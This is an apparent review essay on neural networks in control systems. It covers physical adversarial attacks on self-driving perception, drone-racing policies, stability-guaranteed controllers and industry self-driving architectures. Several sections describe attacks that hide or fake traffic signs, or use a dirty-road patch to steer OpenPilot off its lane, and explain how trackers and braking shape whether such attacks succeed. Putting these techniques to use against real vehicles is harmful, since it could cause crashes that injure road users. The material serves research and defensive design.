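Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of a published attack and a detection network. They put printed stop signs beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 to measure the rate of missed detections at each distance. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) and randomly deleted detections of the sign at those rates. The later stages were conventional code: a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and standard controllers for speed and steering.

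Averaged over all distances, the networks missed the altered signs 5% to 71% of the time, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The tracker explains much of this. Once the network has detected a sign in several frames in a row, the tracker keeps the sign until the network has missed it for a set number of consecutive frames. If each frame had an independent 60% chance of a miss, the probability of six misses in a row would be about 5%, and of 40 in a row about one in a billion. The attacks were also weak near the distance at which the car had to start braking. From 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and in one combination the network still detected the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

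The contrast between 71% and zero exaggerates what the tracker achieved, though. By the measure that gave 71% under attack, the same network missed an ordinary sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only five percentage points. Beyond 20 metres, it missed even the ordinary sign in every frame. The simulation also treated frames as independent. On a real road, the car moves less than a metre between frames, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Misses would then come in long runs, as TaxiNet's errors can, and long runs make a tracker drop an object.

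Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances where missing a sign affects whether the car can stop. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, excluding combinations of network and speed at which the car sometimes ran an ordinary sign. One attack's overall success rate against its network rose only from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the car now ran the sign in all ten trials.

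Even the original version of that attack sometimes worked when the team changed the tracker and the brakes. Across six settings at 35 mph, it caused violations in 18% of runs on average. An earlier version of Autoware set the tracker to drop an object after five missed frames. With those settings, the car ran the sign in half the runs when it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, but always stopped when it braked at 6. Stopping from 35 mph takes 36 metres at the lower rate and 20 metres at the higher one. The network detected the altered sign in only 4% of frames at 30 to 35 metres, but in 88% at 20 to 25 metres, so a car that braked harder could detect the sign late and still stop.

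The same kind of conventional code protected pedestrians less. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs when the pedestrian's T-shirt had an existing attack pattern on it, and in 82% when it had a redesigned pattern.

### Cars that remember signs

Ningfei Wang, who led that study, also led *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested four recent car models from popular brands without access to their software. The team tried three published attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs, with a version of each attack designed on each of two public networks. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others only one, which made 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

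In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two both involved stop signs and the same car, and the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers when their attacks were tested on unfamiliar networks.

Three of the cars stored signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. These three still treated the sign as present until they had passed the spot. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

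This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one. Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, the car needs one second to memorise it, and an attack has a 50% chance of success in each second. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed in all five seconds, which has a probability of 3%. A fake sign has to fool the car in only one of them, which has a probability of 97%. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates on successive stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, then

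P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to attacks on networks whose weights the attacker knows. One method hid a stop sign in 87% of frames, but its success rate falls to 45% under the hiding formula for a car with a memory. The same method's fake stop sign worked in about a third as many frames, but its success rate rises to 88% under the faking formula. Both formulas assume that the stretches are independent. If an attack instead works in every stretch or in none, a 50% success rate stays at 50% for both hiding and faking.

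It isn't clear how much the memory protected the real cars. The car that the attacks fooled had a memory, and the only car without one resisted every attack. Attacks may have failed because the patterns didn't work on the cars' networks, which the researchers couldn't inspect. The low speed also favoured the cars with a memory, because covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. The team recorded which sign the car displayed to the driver, not whether the car would have braked.

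### A dirty patch of road

Some cars have only one estimate of where to steer. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) examines OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars. Its network finds the lane lines in a camera image, and conventional code steers the car between them. The network outputs only lane lines, which are easy to check against the road, but it still has a lot of control over the steering.

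The attack used a patch that looked like a dirty road repair. The researchers added it digitally to recordings of 80 real driving situations and updated the camera's view as the car moved. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, taking 0.9 seconds on average.

OpenPilot's conventional code limits the effect of one bad image by letting the steering angle change by only a quarter of a degree every hundredth of a second. At 72 km/h, one bad image can therefore move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. But the patch stays in view for many frames, so the small turns add up, and each turn changes the next image. A 36-metre patch designed to account for these changes succeeded in every situation, while one designed for a single frame succeeded in half.

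In a simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The team couldn't legally put a patch on a public road, so they fed false lane lines into OpenPilot in a real Toyota Camry driving at 45 km/h. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The Camry test shows how the rest of the car responds once the network is wrong. The evidence that a printed patch can fool the network comes from a paper road at one-twelfth scale, where the false steering angle was within 5% of the intended one.

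The Camry had several safety features that might have helped. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detection as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact. Automatic emergency braking never came on, perhaps because Toyota set it to act only when a collision is almost certain, to avoid false alarms like those that worried Uber. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so the car might have reacted sooner to a real barrier.

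### End-to-end controllers under attack

An end-to-end controller can be just as easy to mislead. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes attacks that caused lane violations and crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator. According to *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), changes too faint for a person to notice can make newer models accelerate abruptly or steer wrongly.

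Many systems with this label still run conventional code after the network, and that code can stop an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patterns in the streets of the CARLA simulator to attack three driving programs from a public competition. In two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, the network predicts points for the car to follow. If these points lead too far from the next GPS point on the route, a rule steers the car towards the GPS point instead. Such rules and the low-level controllers sometimes overrode a network that the attack had fooled.

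Attacks meant to stop the car often worked on several programs, while attacks on the steering needed more tailoring. A likely reason is that a program can use GPS to check a turn against the route, but not to check whether an obstacle is real.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two more CARLA programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with LiDAR. They disturbed only the camera images, using blur, coloured stripes or faint patterns that object detectors misidentify as objects. The table shows some of the driving scores. Each score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. A score of 70 can mean the car finished the route but ran one red light.

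| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe stripes in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Stronger false-object patterns in every frame | 5 | 50 |

Interfuser generally lost less. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to its safety controller, which applies fixed constraints to the network's driving. The controller's caution also made the car so slow that it ran out of time even without an attack. Under constant blur, both programs failed almost completely. The smaller differences mean little, because all the tests used one route of 1,130 metres and Interfuser scored the maximum of 100 in some of the attacked runs.

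The LiDAR worked normally throughout, but a network that receives data from two sensors doesn't automatically use one to check the other. If the camera images were always good during training, the network had no examples of when to rely on the LiDAR instead.

### Checks that an attacker can also target

For lane centring, Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's lane lines with LiDAR, which can detect painted markings by their reflections, or with a detailed stored map. Either could expose a false lane. When they wrote, LiDAR units for automated driving typically cost at least $4,000, and maps took a lot of work to keep accurate. Map comparison also raises false alarms if the car's estimate of its position is slightly off. Filtering the camera image requires neither LiDAR nor a map, but at settings that didn't harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

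Sahu and colleagues instead trained a small network to look for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It could serve as a runtime monitor, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But the training and test data contained the same three kinds of attack, and the attackers did not try to evade the network.

A cross-check between two detectors works only if an attacker can't fool both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof assumes that two detectors rarely fail together, and evidence from ordinary traffic might support that. But an attacker looks for the rare cases when both fail. One physical object can change both the camera image and the LiDAR reading, so using two kinds of sensor doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

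A narrow output makes cross-checks easier to build, because other code can compare a lane line with a map or a sign with earlier frames. It also made the attack more work for Sato and colleagues. Conventional code sat between the network and the steering, so they couldn't easily calculate how a change in the image would affect the steering, and they targeted the shape of the lane lines instead. Neither advantage protected the car, because nothing independent checked those lines before the car steered by them. The GPS rule in NEAT and TCP gave some protection to networks with a wider role. The evidence supports limiting what a network can do unchecked more than giving it a smaller task.

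No published study seems to compare a modular stack with an end-to-end controller under the same attack. A fair comparison would need the same sensors and an equally well-designed attack on each system, since a pattern made for one network may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Existing results can't substitute for this comparison because the studies measured different outcomes: crossing a stop line, displaying a sign, leaving a lane, or losing points in a simulator. The stop-sign, commercial-car and road-patch studies also share several authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

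## Drone racing: where a network with a wider role flew faster

Drone racing makes it easier to compare designs fairly, because different controllers can fly the same drone around the same track and be compared by lap time. Human pilots fly small quadrotors through a series of square gates, watching video from a camera on the drone, and can reach more than 100 km/h. They were still far ahead of autonomous drones in 2019, when a professional pilot finished a championship course in 6 seconds and the two best autonomous drones took 11 and 15, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). By 2022 autonomous drones were beating champions, and their networks did much more than the ones in Neural-Lander and Neural-Fly, which estimate a force.

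### Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone built in Zurich that raced using only its own sensors and computer. One of its two neural networks has the narrow job of finding the corners of the gates in the camera image. Conventional code compares those corners with a map of the track to estimate where the drone is, then combines the result with a second estimate from the drone's motion sensors and a tracking camera.

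The other network, called the policy, flies the drone. It receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and attitude, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four for its own previous command. It outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes, the same commands a human pilot gives. A conventional low-level controller turns these into motor commands.

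The policy therefore replaces both the planner that chooses a path and the controller that follows it. It has about 21,000 weights, not many more than one of the ACAS Xu networks. But an engineer can't read a planned path from it, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't prove that it keeps the drone stable.

The policy learned by trial and error in a simulator. It earned rewards for getting closer to the next gate, keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and lost points for crashing. This took 50 minutes on one workstation, but a policy trained only in an idealised simulator flies badly on a real drone. The team therefore recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, using external motion-capture cameras to measure the drone's exact position, and fitted two residual models:

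- **Acceleration:** the model finds the five most similar moments in the recording and averages the differences between the real and simulated accelerations.
- **Position, velocity and attitude estimates:** the model generates random errors that resemble the recorded ones, so the policy can practise with many different versions.

The team added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift needs these models only for training, whereas Neural-Lander needs its residual model during flight. In simulated tests with realistic air forces or noisy position estimates, Swift completed the track, but a conventional controller following a planned trajectory and two policies trained without residual models couldn't finish a single lap. Those three did better when the team gave them the same data on estimation errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

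In the real races, Swift won five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Vanover and Bitmatta had won international titles, and Schaepper was a three-time Swiss champion. Swift won 15 of the 25 races overall. If it had been evenly matched with the pilots, it would have had about a one in five chance of winning at least that many, so the wins alone don't prove it was better. But it also flew the fastest race, beating the best human time by half a second.

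Swift had some advantages unrelated to its policy. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots took 220 on average. It could also use motion sensors, while the pilots had only video, but their cameras sent four times as many images per second. Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The policy had no information about its opponent, so it couldn't slow down to protect a lead. The pilots could also carry on after a crash, and they coped better with changes in lighting, which could make Swift's perception fail.

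### Why following the fastest path didn't give the best lap

The same laboratory investigated why a learned policy did better than conventional control. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a learned policy with two forms of optimal control, which uses equations for the drone's motion to find the commands that best meet a stated objective.

In *trajectory tracking*, a computer first spends hours calculating the fastest trajectory, which specifies where the drone should be at every moment. During the flight, a controller steers the drone to stay as close to that schedule as possible. *Contouring control* uses a path without a schedule, rewarding progress along the path and penalising distance from it.

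The policy has no path. Its reward at each step is

r = (previous distance to the gate) − (current distance to the gate) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation).

If the drone moves from 10 metres to 9.7 metres from the gate's centre while rotating at 5 radians per second, it gains 0.3 points for the progress and loses 0.05 for the rotation, for a net reward of 0.25. It also loses 10 points for a collision and gains 10 for finishing.

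Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with a simplified model of the drone. They then tested them in a simulation using that model, in a more realistic simulation, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the percentage of successful runs.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
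| Realistic simulation | No success | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No success | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest in the simplified simulation because the planner had used the same equations. But the real drone crashed immediately after launch. The fastest possible trajectory uses all the thrust the motors can produce, so if the battery voltage drops or the drag is higher than expected, the drone falls behind and has no spare thrust to catch up.

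The controller's goal makes this worse, because it is to stay close to the plan rather than to get through the gates. Suppose the plan passes 20 centimetres inside the edge of a gate. Ignoring the drone's width, drifting 25 centimetres towards that edge causes a crash, while drifting 50 centimetres towards the middle is safe. A controller that squares the distance from the plan gives the crash a penalty of 0.0625 and the safe pass a penalty of 0.25, which is four times as large.

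Engineers can leave a reserve by planning with less thrust than the motors can deliver. In earlier work with that reserve, trajectory tracking completed every lap but took 6.12 seconds. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it by hand at the track, while the policy needed neither a reserve nor tuning.

The policy's advantage could have come from reinforcement learning itself or from the goal the policy was given. To find out which, Song and colleagues trained another policy to follow the planned trajectory, using exactly the same objective as the conventional controller. It followed the trajectory less closely than the conventional controller did, and both failed in the realistic simulation. They then compared this policy with one rewarded for progress towards the gates, without varying the simulated drone's properties during training for either. Only the policy rewarded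 for gate progress got through all the gates in the realistic simulation. They conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it was given a better goal, rather than because it was better at reaching a given goal.

This is good evidence against fixing a path in advance, and it is stronger because Romero had developed the contouring controller used in the comparison. But Song and colleagues couldn't give the gate-progress goal to a conventional controller, because standard optimal control can't handle a goal of that mathematical form. An engineer who wants to use the better goal also needs the learning method, at least for now.

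The policy still sent its thrust and rotation commands to a conventional low-level controller and got the drone's position from motion-capture cameras, so the result doesn't count against every interface. Gate progress is also an intermediate goal, which the team used because lap times alone gave the policy too little feedback to learn from. It works better than a planned path because it lets the policy choose another route when something goes wrong.

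A policy flew a more powerful drone for 15 laps without a failure, at up to 108 km/h. It also beat the lap times of the three champions who raced Swift, although the motion-capture system gave it a much better estimate of its position than the pilots had. There is similar evidence from other kinds of racing. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting at the limit of a vehicle's grip, and its examples include a policy that achieved superhuman lap times in the video game Gran Turismo. That policy was also rewarded directly for progress along the track, without a planner.

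### Removing the low-level controller

Swift's policy left motor control to a conventional controller, which needs some spare thrust to correct disturbances. A group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) removed that controller too. The group calls its networks "end-to-end", but they take as input an estimate of the drone's position and motion, not camera images.

In *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control*, Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate 100,000 trajectories calculated to use as little energy as possible. On the real drone, the network dived and overshot its target because the air tilted the drone in a way that the simulator's equations didn't include. The team fixed this by measuring the unexplained turning force in flight and giving it to the network as three extra inputs. The improved network used less energy than a conventional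 trajectory-tracking controller at any speed, although the conventional controller could fly faster. When the team hung a weight on one side of the drone, the network was also faster than the conventional controller.

The group then trained a network for speed. *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a policy that commanded thrust and rotation and left motor control to INDI, one of the conventional controllers that Neural-Fly was also tested against. Each made five flights of six laps around a small track.

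| Network's output | Time in simulation | Average time in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Motor speeds | 15.75 s | 17.35 s |
| Thrust and rotation, with INDI | 17.14 s | 17.40 s |

In simulation, commanding the motors directly saved 1.39 seconds. On the real drone, it saved 0.05 seconds, which is not meaningful because each controller's own times varied by at least 0.3 seconds. The small advantage came from the first lap, when the drone accelerated from hover.

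The motor network lost 1.6 seconds going from simulation to reality, while the network that used INDI lost 0.26. INDI measures how the drone is rotating and corrects the motors until the rotation matches the command, so the policy above it needs only a rough description of how quickly INDI responds. A network that commands the motors has to learn their behaviour from the simulator, and Ferede and colleagues found that the real motor speeds differed from the simulated ones. In this test, the motor network's extra modelling error almost cancelled out the advantage of its extra freedom.

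### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

Two years later, the Delft group won an independently organised competition with a network that commanded the motors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a track with 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. The rules allowed one camera per drone and no motion capture. TU Delft counted 13 autonomous competitors. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), the winning AI began in the agency's own laboratory, where researchers had developed this kind of network for landing spacecraft.

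The control network had three layers of 64 neurons and sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The fastest version completed two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached up to 100 km/h. Delft won the time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

The official results give no finishing time for any of those three pilots in their races against Delft, or for Delft's drone in the final. The drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. The pilot it beat in the semi-final finished a later race in 19.71 seconds, and its opponent in the final had finished the other semi-final in 20.74. Human pilots knocked out two other AI teams in the quarter-finals.

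The simulator also predicted real flights much better than in 2023, and real completion times were close to the simulated averages. It was worse at predicting crashes, partly because it didn't reproduce the errors in the position estimate that came from the camera. The team trained the network on many slightly different drones by varying the simulated drone's properties, which made the network more robust but slower. The most reliable network, trained with the thrust varied by 50%, took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. For the fastest network, the team varied the thrust by only 15%.

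That estimate came from a separate part of the system, in which a network marked the gates in the image and a model of the drone's motion helped calculate its position. At the competition, this separation let the team correct for changes in the camera's angle without retraining the control network. The camera had a flexible mount, so its angle often changed after a crash or repair. The team would then fly the track with one of the safer networks and correct the assumed angle by comparing where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared. Bahnam and colleagues note that policies that fly directly from images haven't yet matched the best systems with a separate position estimate.

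### Wind that wasn't in the training

A network that replaces the whole controller also has to learn to respond to every kind of disturbance. Cuniato, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Fly Omnidirectional Micro Aerial Vehicles with an End-To-End Control Network*, tested this with a drone that can hover at an angle because its six arms rotate. Their network received 51 numbers and commanded all six arms and all six propellers. Training covered the equivalent of 87 days of flight in 40 minutes, but the team still needed about 12 rounds of real flights and retraining before the drone flew stably.

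The network generally matched or outperformed a conventional controller when the drone hovered near the ground, tilted by 60 degrees, or carried an extra 500 grams on one leg. In wind from a fan, the network was still comparable when the drone was level, but when the drone was tilted, it was less accurate than the conventional controller in both position and attitude. The air was blowing straight into the propellers, so the force changed rapidly, whereas the disturbances in training had changed only once every three seconds.

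The drone didn't crash. Adding faster disturbances to the simulator might solve the problem, but the conventional controller didn't need examples of this wind, because it reacts to errors in position and attitude. Cuniato and colleagues planned to try using networks for only one part of the controller and compare them with the full version.

### Adding a network without giving up the proof

In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (October 2025), Pries and Ryll tried to keep a conventional controller's stability while using a network to improve its performance. They started with a geometric controller, which calculates the acceleration needed to return the drone to a planned trajectory. Their network adds a correction to that acceleration.

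The proof depends on the network's inputs. At each step, a model predicts the drone's next state from its current state and the latest command. The network receives the difference between this prediction and the measured state, along with the upcoming part of the planned trajectory. If a gust pushes the drone 2 centimetres further than predicted, the difference is 2 centimetres. The prediction already accounts for the network's own command, so if the model is exact, the difference comes only from the gust, and the network can't react to its own earlier corrections and amplify them.

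The network also has a memory, which could become unstable by itself. To prevent this, Pries and Ryll use a type of network that is always *contracting*. If two copies start with different memories x₀ and x′₀ and then receive the same inputs, the difference after t steps satisfies

|xₜ − x′ₜ| ≤ β αᵗ |x₀ − x′₀|, where α is less than 1.

With β = 1 and α = 0.9, less than 1% of the difference remains after 44 steps. The network's structure guarantees this for any weights that training produces. A limited gust therefore produces a limited correction. For the geometric controller, that correction is another limited disturbance, which the proof assumes the controller can handle.

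No model of a drone is exact, however. If the real drone is heavier than in the model, the prediction error depends partly on the command, so the network can react to its own output. The designers then also have to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, as in Neural-Lander. Pries and Ryll discuss this case only briefly and refer to other work, so their claim of "universal stability guarantees" goes further than their proof.

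In simulation, they compared the design with the geometric controller alone and with model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best commands for the next second or so. The table gives the typical position error in metres and, where reported, the percentage of runs that crashed. The "too fast" trajectories require more thrust than the motors can produce.

| Test | Geometric controller | Predictive controller | Geometric controller + network |
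|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Figure of eight, too fast | 2.04 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Horizontal loop, too fast | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| Vertical loop, too fast | 5.47 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Drone 30% heavier than the model | 0.89, 7% | 0.78, 10% | 0.62, 0% |
| Sideways force of 15 newtons | 0.65, 7% | 0.71, 27% | 0.34, 3% |

The network made little difference on the figure of eight that the drone could follow. On the three trajectories that were too fast for the drone to follow, it reduced the geometric controller's error by at least 40%, but the predictive controller was still better on two of them. The network helped most when the drone differed from the model or when something pushed the drone. The network needed about a fifth of the predictive controller's computing time. On a real drone in strong wind, it followed a racing trajectory more closely than either alternative.

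Neither conventional controller in these tests seems to have estimated an outside force, so part of this advantage may come simply from compensating for one, as with Neural-Lander. The 3% in the last row is one crash in 30 runs. A force of 15 newtons is about twice this drone's weight, so the motors may have reached their limits. If they did, the geometric controller might not stabilise the drone, as the proof assumes it does.

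The design also still follows a planned trajectory, the weakness that Song and colleagues identified. On the trajectories that were too fast, the network learned to cut inside the planned path instead of trying to follow it exactly, which reduces the problem. But Pries and Ryll didn't race it against a policy free to choose its own path, so it is unknown how much lap time the design loses by keeping the proof.

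### Legged and humanoid robots

Makers of walking robots face the same choice. On Spot, a four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics uses a network to tune a conventional controller, which still calculates how the legs move. A poor setting could make Spot stumble, but engineers can restrict the network to settings they have tested. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, claimed in 2026 to have gone much further by replacing its hand-written body control with a network. As in drone racing, the forces in walking are hard to model and a planned movement can quickly become impossible, so a wider role for the network may well help there too. But a company's claim about its own robot is weaker evidence than a test in which competing controllers fly the same drone.

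## Self-driving cars in 2025 and 2026: large networks with checks around them

Companies that build self-driving cars have also given their networks a wider role, but most add something that can override the network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to a few large ones, with a separate check on every path they generate. Tesla trains one network for the whole task and relies on the person in the driver's seat to correct it. NVIDIA, GM and Mobileye also use large networks, each with different safeguards.

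### Why the learned part grew

Waymo uses large models partly because it considers a large collection of small ones impossible to maintain at scale. Larger models also make better use of large datasets, and they can learn which details matter, so engineers don't have to decide in advance.

In a modular stack, engineers make that decision whenever they define an interface, and they may leave out details that the planner needs, such as a van's reversing lights.

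Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, gave similar reasons in a post on X, which Teslarati reported in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* and the blog essay *Introduction* quoted. He argued that nobody can draw a clear boundary between perception, prediction and planning, and that human values are easier to learn from data than to write in code. For example, a driver may cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle, but it is hard to write a rule for how empty the lane must be. Elluswamy conceded that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

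Training the parts separately also rewards each part for its own accuracy instead of for how well the car drives. Suppose one detector misses two of 100 vehicles, both directly ahead of the car, and another misses five, all parked behind a fence. The first detector scores higher if every vehicle counts equally, but the car would drive more safely with the second.

### UniAD: training every part for the plan

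The best-known attempt to fix this is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues described in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). Guan and colleagues call it a conceptual turning point. UniAD takes images from several cameras and has parts that track objects, map the road, forecast how objects will move, predict which areas they will occupy, and plan the car's path.

The parts pass each other *queries* instead of boxes. A query is a list of numbers that represents, for example, one vehicle, and training determines what those numbers encode. Details such as a van's reversing lights can therefore reach the planner if they help it plan.

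Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then trained all the parts together for 20. In the second stage, training also adjusts the weights of the earlier parts to reduce errors in the planned path. Each part still has its own labels, so UniAD, unlike the end-to-end network in the sloping-line experiment, doesn't have to learn everything from the final answer.

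To find out which parts helped, the team trained versions without some of them. The table shows how far the planned path was from the human driver's and how often it would have hit something.

| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks on shared image features, with unconnected outputs | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Planner only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
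| Planner with tracking, mapping and motion forecasting | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| Full UniAD, which adds occupancy prediction | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Training the tasks side by side without connecting them produced worse plans than leaving the intermediate tasks out. Connecting them cut the collision rate by more than half. The unconnected version was still a single network with shared image features, so the experiment doesn't compare UniAD with a conventional stack of separately trained parts.

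The largest fall in collisions came with occupancy prediction, and joint training may not deserve all the credit for it. After UniAD has planned a path, a hand-written optimiser moves the path away from squares of road that the network expects to be occupied. It looks for the path with the lowest cost, where

cost = λ₁ × (distance from the original path)² + λ₂ × (sum of the penalties for nearby occupied squares).

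The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between staying on the original path and keeping clear of obstacles. For a square at distance s from the path, the penalty is

e^(−s² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

If σ is 1 metre, an occupied square on the path adds 0.40, one a metre away adds 0.24, and one two metres away adds 0.05. The optimiser therefore moves the path slightly away from the original to gain more clearance.

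In a separate test, adding this optimiser cut the collision rate, averaged over three points in time, from 0.73% to 0.53%. It also moved the path about 7 centimetres further from the human driver's. Part of UniAD's safety advantage therefore seems to come from conventional code that uses a readable output of the network. This code does not move the path away from a vehicle that is missing from the occupancy prediction, because that vehicle adds no penalty.

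Joint training involves compromises too. UniAD's tracking score was 0.36, against 0.38 for a method designed only for tracking, and its motion forecasts became slightly less accurate when the team added the planner. Hu and colleagues accept this because they want perception to support planning. The compromise may be less acceptable to an engineer who wants to check perception by itself.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

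All these UniAD figures come from open-loop tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a closed loop.

Recordings contain real traffic that is hard to simulate, but they can make planning look too easy. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) questions this kind of test. "Ego status" means the car's own motion, such as its speed. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second on a straight road, it will probably be about 30 metres further on in three seconds. A network could predict this without using its cameras, so a small average error may be a poor measure of how well it understands the road.

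Later results also conflict on which intermediate tasks a network needs. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, a network that doesn't need UniAD's hand-labelled sub-tasks. Its planned path had a collision rate of 0.43% three seconds ahead, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and UAD ran 3.4 times as fast. In closed-loop tests on long routes in the CARLA simulator, its driving score was 41 points higher than that of VAD, a network similar in design to UniAD.

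*PARA-Drive* (2024) kept the modules but placed them in parallel instead of in sequence, and reported collision rates on nuScenes up to 43% lower than in earlier work. *UniTeD* (2026) again found that planning improved when perception and planning learned together. It then used diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into an answer, for perception as well as planning, but this added only 0.7 points to the driving score. These studies support joint training, but they differ on what should sit between the cameras and the plan.

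Conventional planning has held up better than this research might suggest. In 2023, a rule-based planner that used one learned part for forecasting won a contest on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark for planners. But nuPlan gives planners the positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. The contest therefore provided good evidence about planning rules but did not test how much information a real perception system would have lost.

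### What five companies let their networks do

Each company describes its own system, and none of these descriptions amounts to an independent test. The table compares the designs.

| Company | Main learned parts | Readable information before the trajectory | What can overrule the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network from cameras to trajectory | None that the design requires | The human driver |
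| Waymo | Perception, prediction, planning and much of the check | Objects, their attributes and the road layout | A separate validation layer |
| NVIDIA | A reasoning model that proposes a trajectory | The conventional stack's outputs and the model's stated reasons | An arbitration layer, which can choose the conventional stack's trajectory |
| GM | Shared sensor processing, perception and planning | Tracked objects and maps | Limits based on physics, drivable space and safety margins |
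| Mobileye | Separate models for sensing, planning and acting | The results of each stage | A guardian that can switch to a fallback |

**Tesla.** Andrej Karpathy, who once led self-driving research at Tesla, said the plan was for the network to "eat through the stack", according to pnote.eu's *Rest in pieces*. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier that seeks European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), describes a network that learns from human driving and takes most of its information from eight cameras. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible. An in-car system monitors the driver's attention, gives increasingly urgent warnings, and slows the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond.

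The dossier argues that nobody should judge the system's safety by its manoeuvres alone, because the driver and the monitoring are part of the design. This is reasonable for a supervised product, but it means the results can't show how safe the network would be alone. Uber's test car in Tempe also depended on an attentive operator, but Tesla's cars have automatic emergency braking as another backup. The dossier counts emergency braking events while the system is driving, so the braking evidently stays on, unlike in Uber's Volvo.

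Waymo published *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) while under scrutiny over deadly incidents involving pets, as Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*. The publication describes one large model with two routes from the sensors. A fast route combines cameras, LiDAR and radar, and outputs both a list of objects and *embeddings*, which are lists of learned numbers like UniAD's queries. A slower route uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, this model can suggest turning around.

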